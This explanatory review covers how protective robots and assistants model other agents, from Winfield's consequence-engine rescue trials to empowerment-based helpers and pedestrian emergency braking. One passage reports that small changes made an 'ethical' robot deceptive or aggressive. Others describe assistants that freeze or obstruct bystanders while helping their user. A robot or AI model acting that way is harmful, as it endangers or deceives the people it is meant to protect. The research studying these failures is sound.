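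The rescue relied on the stand-in's own obstacle avoidance, which turned it away from the hole when the rescuer came close. A man looking at his phone might also stop for a robot, or he might step round it and keep going.

The researchers then added a second stand-in, so that two robots were heading for the hole at about the same time. They deliberately gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on one. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved both robots in 3, one in 16 and neither in 14 (42%), although there was time to save at least one. Videos showed that it sometimes started towards one robot, detected the other, changed direction and reached neither in time.

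In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) blame this dithering on a lack of memory. The engine starts each cycle from scratch, so nothing in it favours finishing a rescue already under way. They add that a robot that always stuck to its first decision would be just as bad, but it would probably have done better in their trials. The dithering robot saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger. If there was always time to save one of the two, a robot that stuck to its first decision would have saved at least 33. Sticking to that decision would be a mistake in other cases, for example if the first person saw the hole and stopped. But a more detailed model of the two stand-ins would probably not have helped, because the rescuer already predicted that both would fall.

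### Rescue trials with humanoid robots

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used two NAO humanoid robots, a rescuer and a stand-in for a human, in an arena with two destinations, one of them dangerous. The stand-in walked at about 3 centimetres a second and the rescuer at up to 8, so the rescuer had time to get in front of it.

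The rescuer first works out which destination the stand-in is heading for by checking which of the two is closer to the direction of its gaze. It then considers going to either destination or to one of three points on the stand-in's expected path, and drops any option that it could not reach before the stand-in. For each remaining option, it predicts that both robots will walk in a straight line and will stop if they come within half a metre of each other. It scores the stand-in's safety by the predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous place:

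safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If an option would leave the stand-in with a score of 0.75 or less, which means within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the rescuer ranks that option by this score alone. If the stand-in would be safer than that, the rescuer considers its own safety and any order it has received.

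Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments with the same code:

- The stand-in stayed where it was. The rescuer's preset destination was the dangerous one, and it went to the safe one instead.
- The stand-in ordered the rescuer to go to the dangerous place, and it obeyed.
- The stand-in walked towards the danger. The rescuer blocked its path, although this took the rescuer closer to the danger than the stand-in was, and then continued to its own destination.
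- The stand-in did the same after ordering the rescuer to go elsewhere. The rescuer disobeyed until it had stopped the stand-in, and then carried out the order.

This is the order of priority in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety before obedience and obedience before self-preservation. Winfield (2018) reports in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the robot intervened reliably over five trials. Five trials are too few to rule out frequent failures, because a robot that failed in 30% of rescues would still succeed five times in a row about one time in six.

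Winfield also describes trials of the same robot with two stand-ins in danger. The robot dithered again, and in three of five trials it set off towards one stand-in and then switched to the other. This happened even though the code included a safeguard against needless switching, under which the robot enforces its best option only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best.

### Prediction compared with plain obstacle avoidance

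None of these trials compared the consequence engine with a simpler way of rescuing another agent. Blum and colleagues did compare it with obstacle avoidance alone, but for the robot's own safety. A robot had to travel along a corridor 2.2 metres long and one metre wide, among five others that moved straight ahead and turned away from obstacles. It made 54 real runs with each method.

| Average per run | Obstacle avoidance alone | Consequence engine |
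|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

Winfield later said that the likelihood of another robot coming this close falls to zero, which is a slight exaggeration. The engine clearly made the robot safer by this measure, but it also made the journey longer and slower.

However, the two robots differed in more than their ability to predict. The one with plain obstacle avoidance used infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres, while the other received everyone's position from a motion-capture system. The first robot avoided collisions, but it could not keep 22 centimetres away from others because it could not detect them at that distance. A fairer test would give both robots the same tracking data and let the simpler one turn away from anything within, say, 30 centimetres.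 Prediction would probably still help in a crowded corridor, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

### What these robots know about others

Of the five levels, Winfield's rescuers mostly have a dynamics model. He calls it ballistic because it assumes that others keep their present speed and direction unless something is in the way. The model was unusually good in the corridor experiment because the simulator ran the same control program as the other robots, but no such copy exists for a person. Blum and colleagues reply that simple rules work quite well for describing some human crowds, such as pedestrians on a pavement or people fleeing in a panic.

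The humanoid rescuer also infers a goal, but in a very limited sense. It infers which of two places the stand-in is walking to, and the experimenters had programmed the stand-in to turn its head towards that place. The stand-in also walked in a straight line, so extending its path would have given much the same answer.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe how inferring a person's goal could help a robot protect them. Suppose a woman is running down a corridor with a package for room 221, and opening the door of that room is dangerous. A robot that only extends her path won't detect the danger until she reaches for the handle. If it can infer where the package is going, it can stop her much earlier. They call a general model of human behaviour a daunting challenge, but they think models for particular settings, such as a factory floor, may be enough.

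The group did build a robot that infers goals more fully, but for imitation rather than protection. It watches another robot take a detour and simulates other routes to the same place. If the direct route was open, it infers that the detour was part of the goal and copies it. If an obstacle blocked the direct route, it ignores the detour and goes straight there.

The rescuers assume by default that everyone is unaware of the danger. In one version, the rescuer could call out "danger!" If the stand-in replied "ok, understood", the rescuer reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and let it walk on. This works partly like attributing a belief, because the rescuer treats an informed person differently from an uninformed one. But its whole model of the other's mind is this one label, which a fixed phrase changes, so it would also let someone who replied without listening walk on.

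Winfield also claims that a different experiment demonstrates false beliefs. Two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on, each predicting that the other would go straight ahead. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the fifth, each turned into the other's path, and they blocked each other, as people sometimes do on a pavement, before getting past. Each robot had a false belief about where the other would go, but neither represented the other as having a false belief, which is what psychologists test for.

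Winfield accepts that the robots do not know about minds. He writes that a robot may not need theory of mind to behave ethically, although predicting people's intentions would let it do more. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) similarly argue that a robot's model of people only has to match the robot's own complexity and the setting it works in.

### A bystander that works out what others can see

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, find Winfield's approach instructive but object that his experiments include no distinction between what the robot knows and what the other agent believes. They think this distinction is part of what separates theory of mind from plain prediction. They are right about the experiments, because although the e-puck stand-in could not detect the hole, the rescuer would have predicted the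 same straight path for one that could. This does not make Winfield's robots bad at rescuing, because a robot that assumes everyone is unaware of danger will mostly err by interrupting people who know what they are doing.

Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the difference matters. A bystander and two pedestrians move around a simulated seven-by-seven grid toward their own destinations, and the danger is that they collide. Walls block their view, so a pedestrian can step into the path of another it could not see. There are three types of pedestrian. A reckless one heads for its destination and ignores everyone else, an experienced one has learned to avoid the agents it can see, and a cautious one also keeps away from walls.

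The bystander's decisions come from a spiking neural network, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses much as nerve cells do. Its modules imitate the functions of different brain areas. Suppose the bystander can see an experienced pedestrian about to walk past the end of a wall and a second pedestrian coming the other way behind it.

1. The perspective-taking module removes from the bystander's view whatever the first pedestrian cannot see, which here is the second pedestrian.
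2. The policy-inference module looks at how the first pedestrian has been moving and classifies it as reckless, experienced or cautious.
3. The action-prediction module combines the reduced view with this classification and predicts the next move. An experienced pedestrian that sees nobody ahead will walk on.
4. The state-evaluation module compares the predicted move with what the bystander knows about the surroundings, and judges whether it is safe.

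If the move is unsafe, the bystander stops the pedestrian from making it. The first step is essential in this example because, if the hidden pedestrian stayed in the picture, the bystander would expect an experienced pedestrian to avoid it and would do nothing.

Zhao and colleagues ran 100 random layouts for each type of pedestrian, with and without the module. The module clearly reduced collisions for reckless and experienced pedestrians but made almost no difference for cautious ones, who rarely collided anyway. In one layout, the bystander stepped in to help an experienced pedestrian but left a cautious one alone because it predicted that the cautious one would move away from the wall.

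The researchers also compared the network with an earlier model from their own group, which can only predict agents that behave as the bystander itself does. Each agent started with 50 points and lost 3 for every time step, 40 for a collision and 10 for helping someone. These are the bystander's average scores:

| Type of pedestrian | New model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 35.93 | 36.00 |
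| Experienced | 37.28 | 36.18 |
| Cautious | 37.76 | 36.26 |

Each intervention lowers the score by 10 points, so the 1.5-point gap in the last row would mean about 15 fewer interventions per hundred runs, if nothing else differed. With reckless pedestrians there was practically no gap. Recognising the type of pedestrian seems to have helped the bystander avoid needless interventions, but the scores do not show that it prevented more collisions.

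*Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source platform for brain-inspired AI that includes this experiment. The platform lists it under social cognition, next to a test in which robots recognise themselves in a mirror.

### What the comparisons can show

When Zhao and colleagues removed the module, the bystander stopped helping and walked to its own destination. The experiment therefore compares a bystander that helps with one that never does. Almost any method of stopping pedestrians in the right places would have prevented some collisions. For instance, the bystander could stop anyone who was about to pass the end of a wall while somebody else was close behind the wall. This rule needs no information about what pedestrians can see or how careful they are. It would interrupt some who would have turned away in time, but it might prevent just as many collisions as the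 full model, and nobody has compared the two.

The researchers also built the world to suit the model. The world has three types of pedestrian and walls that hide pedestrians, and the bystander has one module for hidden views and another for telling the types apart. The good results show that the modules work and are useful in that world, but not how many real dangers have the same structure. A drunk pedestrian would fit none of the three types, and the bystander would have to treat that pedestrian as one of them.

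*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. Two simulated agents have to swap places between opposite corners of a three-by-three grid, and if they collide they are stuck for good. Without theory of mind, both cut through the central square and collided. When one of them had a separate model of the other's beliefs and goals, it went round the edge and both arrived. But the agents without theory of mind lacked even a reasonable dynamics model. Each expected the other to choose at random among its possible moves, which gave the other only a one-in-four chance of entering the central square from its corner. Predicting that the other agent would head for the opposite corner should have been enough to avoid the collision, without any information about its beliefs.

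All these comparisons test an agent that predicts well against one that barely predicts at all or, in the corridor experiment, has much poorer sensors. They support the claim that some model of others is useful. To find out which level of modelling produces the benefit, an experimenter would have to add the levels one at a time, starting with a good cue-triggered response, and count both accidents and needless interventions. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with their earlier model comes closest to this, because the two models differ mainly in their ability to recognise different types of pedestrian. Even a perfect ablation would show only that one particular agent depends on a component, and another design might protect people without it.

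### Whether prediction is enough

A robot that can predict an accident could also use that prediction to cause one. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield made small changes to the same architecture, and the robot behaved competitively or aggressively towards the stand-in. Winfield writes that it was surprisingly easy to make an ethical robot deceptive in this way.

The formula from the humanoid experiments shows why. Suppose the stand-in will reach the dangerous place if the rescuer does nothing, and will stop a metre away if the rescuer blocks its path. The stand-in's safety score is 0.08 in the first case and 0.999 in the second, so the rescuer blocks the path. If a programmer replaced the safety score with one minus the safety score, the values would become 0.92 and 0.001, and the robot would let the stand-in walk on. Both robots would have the same simulator, goal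 inference and predicted paths. In that arena the altered robot could do little more harm than failing to intervene, but a robot that people trusted for directions could send them towards the danger.

The two robots are stronger evidence against sufficiency than the studies of prisoners with psychopathy, because the engineers know that both robots have the same model of the other agent. The harmful robot also has the fifth level, information about what counts as harm, and uses it to choose the more harmful option, so a lack of that information can't explain its behavior. The helpful robot differs only in the goal its designers gave it. Zhao and colleagues' bystander likewise helps because of a fixed instruction to intervene when another agent is unsafe, even though it loses points by helping.

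Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man have explored how an agent might come to help without such an instruction. In their simulations, each agent learns to keep its internal state within healthy limits, much as an animal regulates its energy or temperature (homeostasis). Helping appeared when the researchers coupled the agents' internal states, so that one agent's distress worsened the other's condition, but not when an agent could only observe its partner's state.

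The coupling matters because it can make giving away food reduce an agent's own discomfort. Suppose giving away some food increases the agent's need by one unit and reduces its partner's need by three. If the agent also feels a fraction c of its partner's need, giving changes its total discomfort by 1 − 3c, so it is better off giving if c is greater than one third. If c is zero, the agent gains nothing by giving, however accurately it can observe its partner's hunger.

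The coupled agent has a reason to help, and it doesn't have to infer its partner's goals or beliefs. But coupling alone only makes an agent respond to distress that already exists, so, like an ant's response to a signal, it would not help the man in the corridor. An agent could learn to connect the open door with the distress that follows a fall, but only after experiencing some falls or foreseeing them in a simulator like Winfield's.

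Coupling could also backfire, because an agent that suffers when its partner suffers can sometimes feel better by moving away. This may have happened with the rats that avoided a struggling cagemate. A designer could prevent this in a robot by making the coupling work at any distance, but the robot would then need a way to know how the person was doing when they were out of sight.

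## Assistance with and without inferring a person's goals

A robot whose condition worsens when its partner's does has a reason to help, but it still has to work out what would help. Some researchers build assistants that infer what a person wants and help them get it. Others build assistants that ignore the person's goal and try to keep as many options open to the person as possible. Most experiments concern everyday help, such as clearing a path or passing ingredients. The second approach is also relevant to protection, because a serious injury usually takes away many of a person's options.

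### Inferring a goal and acting on it

A helper can infer goals by inverse planning, starting with a list of possible goals and applying Bayes' rule after each action:

P(goal | actions so far) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | goal) × P(action 2 | goal) × …

Suppose a robot controls the doors of a house. From the hall, the owner goes to the kitchen 60% of the time, the garden 30% and the cellar 10%. She now takes two steps towards the garden side of the hall. Each step has a probability of 0.2 if she wants the kitchen, 0.8 if she wants the garden and 0.5 if she wants the cellar.

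| Goal | Before she moves | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 60% | 29% | 10% |
| Garden | 30% | 59% | 80% |
| Cellar | 10% | 12% | 10% |

If opening the garden door saves her ten seconds when the robot is right and delays her by thirty when it is wrong, the robot should open it once the probability that the garden is her goal passes 75%. So it should wait after the first step and open the door after the second.

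Now suppose the cellar stairs are broken. The robot should warn her even though the chance that she is going there is still only about 10%, because a warning takes two seconds and a fall could put her in hospital. A robot can often help someone by acting on their most likely goal, but to protect them it has to weigh each possible goal by the harm that could follow from it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) described this kind of problem in a general form called the assistance game. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the person and the robot work together to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, so the robot has to learn them from what she does. In the example, opening the garden door after one step would delay her by nearly seven seconds on average, so a robot that shares her reward does better to wait or ask.

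The shared reward also gives the robot a motive to help, which a model of the person alone would not. But even if the robot knows what she wants, she may not know that the stairs are broken. If the robot took her walking toward the cellar as a sign that she accepted the risk, it would let her fall.

Du and colleagues point out that goal inference can also fail because the robot's list of possible goals is wrong. If the owner is going to a fuse box beside the garden door, and the fuse box isn't on the list, the robot still becomes 80% sure that she wants the garden. It may then open the door for her and block the fuse box with it.

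### Empowerment

Du and colleagues tried to do without the list. Their assistant increases the person's empowerment, which measures in bits how much someone's actions can influence their future state:

E(s) = max I(a₁…a_T ; s_T | s) = max [ H(s_T | s) − H(s_T | a₁…a_T, s) ]

Here s is the current state, a₁…a_T is a sequence of T actions, and s_T is the state they lead to. H(s_T | s) is the uncertainty about that final state, and the second H is the uncertainty left once the actions are known. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

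If the result of every action is certain, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. A person who can reach 16 squares of floor has 4 bits of empowerment, one shut in a cubicle of four squares has 2 bits, and one in a pit with no exit has log₂ 1 = 0. A person on sheer ice who might end up on any of 16 squares, whatever they did, would also have zero empowerment, because they would have no control over which square it was.

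A helper that acts to keep the person's empowerment high will therefore guard the edge of the pit without knowing where the person is going. But it has to look ahead, because a helper that considered only the present moment would leave the edge open. The pit is itself one of the 16 places the person can reach, so a barrier reduces their options to 15 and lowers their empowerment by about 0.09 bits.

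Suppose instead that the helper adds up empowerment over all future steps, weighting each step at 90% of the one before. The total is 40 bits with no barrier and no fall, and 39.1 bits with a barrier. If the person has a probability q of falling at the next step and is safe after that, the expected total without a barrier is 40 − 36q. The barrier therefore gives a higher expected total when q is above about 2.6%. This calculation doesn't use the person's destination, but q depends on how they are moving, so the helper still needs at least a rough dynamics model to judge when to step in.

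Empowerment also takes the place of the danger scores that Winfield's group wrote into its robots. It is an imperfect substitute, because a burnt hand is very painful but may not change which squares a person can reach.

### When help gets in the way

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated room where heavy blocks trapped a person either in a corner or in the centre. An assistant could move the blocks, but it couldn't see the goal that the person was heading straight for. It either inferred the goal from the person's steps or maximised the person's empowerment, which it estimated by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories. Each version had 100 trials with random goals.

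| Assistant | Success, corner | Success, centre | Average steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 100% | 1.9 |

The averages leave out failed trials, so they make the assistants that often failed look better than they were. Goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and quicker when its list of possible goals was short and correct, but it failed in about half the trials in the centre when the list was wrong or very long.

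The assistant failed because it put a block on top of the goal. The person walked up to the block and waited. With the person no longer moving, the assistant got no more evidence about the goal, and both stayed where they were until time ran out. Du and colleagues note that an assistant that then switched to empowerment would move the block away. A real person would probably point or complain, so the simulation exaggerates how long such a mistake would last. But some of the people who most need protection, such as stroke survivors, may be unable to do either.

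### One-way doors

People sometimes want to give up options. Suppose a nurse at the end of her shift wants to leave a ward through a door that locks behind her. She can reach 16 squares in the ward and only four in the lobby outside, so a helper that looked just a few steps ahead would count her departure as a loss of 2 bits and might block the door. Looking further ahead would solve this, because the lobby leads to the street. But it wouldn't help a patient who wants an anaesthetic, because being unable to move is the purpose of the treatment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) don't want assistants to stop couples from having children, even though a child leaves parents with fewer choices of holiday.

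*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) reports this failure in a small grid. A leader agent wanted an apple at the end of a dead end, and a helper learned to maximise the number of states the leader could reach. When the helper counted only states a few moves away but gave heavy weight to later steps, it blocked the entrance to the dead end. With a longer horizon, the helper stayed out of the way. In another grid, the same long-horizon helper stood on a switch to hold a door open, which let the leader get its apple.

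The right horizon can be hard to find. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du's assistant in both grids with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 and left the dead end clear only with horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids.

Du and colleagues met a similar problem when they tested their idea on people. Twenty volunteers played Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained to land successfully and 50 with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. On average, the volunteers landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it, mainly because the second copilot slowed and steadied the craft.

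When the researchers made the bonus too large, however, the copilot hovered and stopped the player from landing at all, because a craft on the ground has few places left to go. They chose the size of the bonus by testing which value gave the most landings, and both copilots' training reward also included landing. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding empowerment can improve an assistant that already has some information about the person's goal, but not that empowerment works alone.

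### Guarding another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran a simulated game of tag in which three helpers learned to protect a leader from three pursuers. Neither the leader nor the pursuers could see the helpers. The helpers' reward was the leader's "immediate choice", the entropy of its next action, which is high when the leader has several good ways to run and low when it is cornered. The helpers learned to defend the leader actively, and the pursuers caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's own reward.

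Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that a substitute for the leader's reward worked better than the reward itself because it gave the helper more to learn from. A helper given the leader's reward learns mostly when the leader is caught, whereas the substitute, the leader's immediate choice, changes at every step. This is an advantage for a protector, which should learn from danger before anyone gets hurt.

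But immediate choice doesn't distinguish freedom from confusion. It is high for someone lost in smoke who might turn any way, and almost zero for someone running for the only fire exit. A helper rewarded for increasing it would have some reason to keep people undecided. The longer-range version, which measures the entropy of the person's future position, has a related flaw, since it gives 4 bits to the person sliding on ice.

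### Learning from what people actually do

Du's method counts every state a person could reach. Myers and colleagues instead measure "effective empowerment", which counts only the influence that people exert through the actions they actually take. The helper learns to estimate how likely each future state is, both with and without knowing the person's current action, and its reward is based on the difference:

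reward = log [ P(future state | present state, person's action) / P(future state | present state) ]

For example, if someone at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time, and the two ways lead to different rooms, their effective empowerment is 1 bit. If they turn left nine times in ten, it is 0.47 bits. If they always turn left, it is zero, even if the way to the right is open.

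A fire exit that nobody uses on ordinary days therefore adds nothing to anyone's effective empowerment, so a helper trained on ordinary days would lose nothing by blocking it with boxes. Du's measure does count the exit if it is within the horizon.

Myers and colleagues prove that, with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the reward a person can expect. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee also holds only on average over those goals, so a helper could meet it while obstructing the few people who want to go through a one-way door.

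They tested their helper in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, by pairing it with a simulated cook that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their helper, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward and 5 with Du's. In a kitchen where the two players had different advantages, the scores were 72, 59, 60 and 37, in the same order. An assistant that misjudges what a person wants can evidently be worse than one that acts at random.

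These helpers don't infer goals, but all of them use some information about the person:

| Helper | What it tries to increase | What it needs to know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, blocks | Number of distinct outcomes the person can reach | Which moves the person can make |
| Du and colleagues, lander | Spread of final positions, plus successful landings | How the craft moves, and the player's last 20 inputs |
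| Franzmeyer and colleagues, small grids | Number or variety of states the leader can reach | How the leader has moved in the past |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, tag | Entropy of the leader's next action | The leader's own decision-making networks, which the researchers supplied |
| Myers and colleagues | Influence of the person's actual actions | What the person does at each step, and what tends to follow |

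This is mostly the kind of information a dynamics model contains. In the game of tag, the helpers' reward depended on something a robot couldn't observe in a real person, although Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that a helper could learn to approximate it by watching. Myers and colleagues' helper learns by trial and error, which is acceptable in a kitchen game but not when an error could let someone fall down the stairs.

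### Bystanders

A helper that protects one person's options can take away somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid. The assistant learned to help only the user. They say that it disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would be with a reference assistant that acts at random:

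D = J(bystander, random assistant) − J(bystander, trained assistant) > 0

The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. Each kind was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal. The figures are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
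|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could only push or pull boxes, but very different ones when it could do more. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's route. The assistant that maximised empowerment had a cruder model of the bystander but treated it better. It already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

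The table shows how often bystanders lost empowerment, but not how much. Whether a bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the reference, which here is a random assistant. In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never let them out. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but compared with no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. The counterfactual definition of harm depends on a default action in the same way.

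Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. A robot that keeps a corridor clear for a frail patient faces the same trade-off between the patient and everyone else who needs the corridor, and empowerment doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

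### Intentions and possible futures

People can walk into danger while doing what they intend. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) compares a robot that reasons about intentions with one that reasons about what might happen. Its example is somebody getting ready at home while the weather gets worse.

The intention system has a list of four goals, each requiring four actions. To go hiking, the person has to collect a backpack, a compass and a water bottle and then go outside. To watch television, they need the water bottle, sugar, tea and the remote control. The system computes the shortest plan for each goal and infers that the person is pursuing the goal with the fewest actions left. If they pick up the backpack first, hiking has three actions left and the other goals have four, so the robot fetches the compass. If they pick up the water bottle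 first, hiking and television are tied, and the robot does nothing.

This robot is helpful in a narrow way. Once everything is packed, it tells the hiker that they are ready to leave, but its method does not account for hail.

The prediction system needs no goals. It works out which states could follow if the robot did nothing, including the effects of the person's own actions, and uses a score from 0 to 1 for how desirable each state is. One of its rules compares the worst predicted state with the benefit of acting now:

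opportunity = min(1 − desirability of the worst predicted state, benefit of acting now)

If the hiker could be caught in hail within two steps, a state with a desirability of 0.1, and a warning would keep every predicted state at 0.8 or higher, the warning scores min(1 − 0.1, 0.8) = 0.8. Like Winfield's consequence engine, this system can protect someone by predicting events, provided its designers have specified which events are bad.

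Buyukgoz and colleagues then combined the two systems and found that the combination could account for more of what matters in the scenario. To put intentions on the same scale as predictions, they temporarily lower the desirability of the present state when the robot recognises an unfulfilled intention (from 0.7 to 0.1 in their illustration) and raise the desirability of the state that helping would produce (from 0.3 to 0.9). Fetching the compass would then score min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9, and the robot would do it before giving the warning.

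The robot reconsiders whenever the situation changes, so it might give the warning next, but the delay could matter if the danger were more urgent. Buyukgoz and colleagues adjust the values by a fixed amount and acknowledge that there may be better ways. In a robot meant to protect people, this adjustment determines whether a person's goals take priority over what might happen to them. Neither inferring goals nor predicting outcomes can settle which should come first.

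### Robots that act without being asked

A robot that anticipates people's needs also changes what they do next. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that researchers have overlooked this by testing robots on recordings of human behaviour. If the robot puts a cereal bowl in the wrong place, the person in the recording carries on as before, whereas a real person has to find the bowl and move it. The robot then faces a situation that wasn't in its training data.

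They simulated three households in which robots moved objects in anticipation of what the users would need. In one version, a language model played the user and could accept, undo or correct what the robot did. In the other, the user followed a script and adapted only when an object was not where it should be. The figures below are the actions the robot saved the user, minus the actions the user took to undo its mistakes, as a percentage of the actions the user would have taken without a robot.

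| Robot | Basis for its actions | User played by a language model | Scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | Predicts the user's next actions | 2% | 17% |
| STREAK | Predicts the next state of the home | −160% | 20% |
| Plain language model | Predicts the user's next actions | −175% | 20% |
| GAP | Infers present goals and anticipates later ones | 18% | 31% |
| Oracle | Knows what the user will do next | 44% | 51% |

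STREAK had scored well on recordings, but with the user who could respond, it created about 1.6 extra actions for every action the user would have taken without it. Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, did better than the other methods with both users. They say this is partly because a goal such as making breakfast stays the same when the user reorders the steps, so a prediction of the goal can still be right when a prediction of the next action is wrong.

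This is some evidence that goal inference is useful, but GAP also learns which of its actions the user tends to reject and avoids repeating them. A fair test would give the other robots the same ability. Nobody has yet run these tests with real users. The score also counts all actions equally, so a robot that saved its owner a fifth of the housework could score well even if it left a bread knife within a toddler's reach.

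### Intentions inside agents not built to infer them

GAP has a separate component for inferring goals. Designers can instead train a single neural network with many partners and hope that it learns to recognise what each one is doing. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such a network often learns one compromise strategy that works tolerably with everybody. Their agent has several strategies, each specialised for a different type of partner. It chooses between them using a separate network's estimate of the partner's intentions, such as whether they mean to pick up an onion. In Overcooked, this agent worked better with unfamiliar partners than a single network did, and its advantage grew with the number of partners used in training.

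Even so, a network can learn some information about intentions without a component designed for it. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, which required each agent to go to a different one. From the beginning of a trial, the activity inside each agent's network carried information about which landmarks the other agents would go to, although the networks had no special memory for tracking others. The theorem that general agents contain world models gives reason to expect something similar in more capable agents, though it concerns the environment as a whole rather than the goals of the agents in it.

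The information these agents had about others therefore varied with those others, which is the first condition for an implicit model. The easier it was to predict the targets from positions alone, the weaker this evidence is. An agent that starts next to a landmark will probably go there, so a network that records only positions also contains a good deal of information about targets. Matiisen and colleagues call what they found rudimentary, and a building block for reading more complex intentions.

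The second condition is that the agent uses the information. To test this, an experimenter could alter the activity of the agent's network so that it indicated a different target for one of the other agents. If the agent then gave up its own landmark to avoid a clash that would not have happened, it was using its information about the other agent's intention.

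## Protective machines and guide dogs in everyday use

Matiisen and colleagues had to search a trained network for signs that it tracked other agents. Machines that protect people on roads and in factories are easier to examine, because their designers mostly chose what information about people to include. Many of these machines have also been in use for years, so there is evidence of how well they protect people outside the laboratory.

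### Time to collision

Automatic emergency braking slows a car when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers now fit these systems to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Many systems also brake for pedestrians.

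These systems depend on an estimate of the time to collision. The motoring association AAA defines this in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) as the time left before a crash if the car and pedestrian both keep their current speed and path. If the car is a distance d from the point of impact and travelling at speed v, the time to collision is d/v.

Take a car that needs 0.3 seconds to apply its brakes and then slows by 8 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is:

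stopping distance = 0.3v + v²/(2 × 8)

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second, the car needs 3.3 + 7.7 = 11 metres to stop, so it must react at least one second before the collision would happen. At 72 km/h it needs 31 metres and must react at least 1.55 seconds before.

Now a woman walks towards the road at 1.5 metres a second, on course to meet the car. At the last moment when the slower car can still stop, she is 1.5 metres from its path. For the faster car, she is 2.3 metres away. She could easily stop within either distance, so both cars might brake for somebody who was going to wait at the kerb. But the faster car has to decide earlier, when she has more time to change her mind, so it would gain more from knowing whether she has seen it and means to wait.

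Time to collision contains none of that, because it is a dynamics model of the simplest kind.

### What the crash records show

IIHS compared crash rates for identical cars with and without pedestrian braking in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). The study covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. Cars with the system hit pedestrians 27% less often, and crashes that injured a pedestrian were 30% less frequent. For nearly 650 of the crashes, the records also gave the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing:

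| Conditions | Reduction in the odds of hitting a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | 33% |
| Night, without street lighting | None |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | None |
| Car turning | None |

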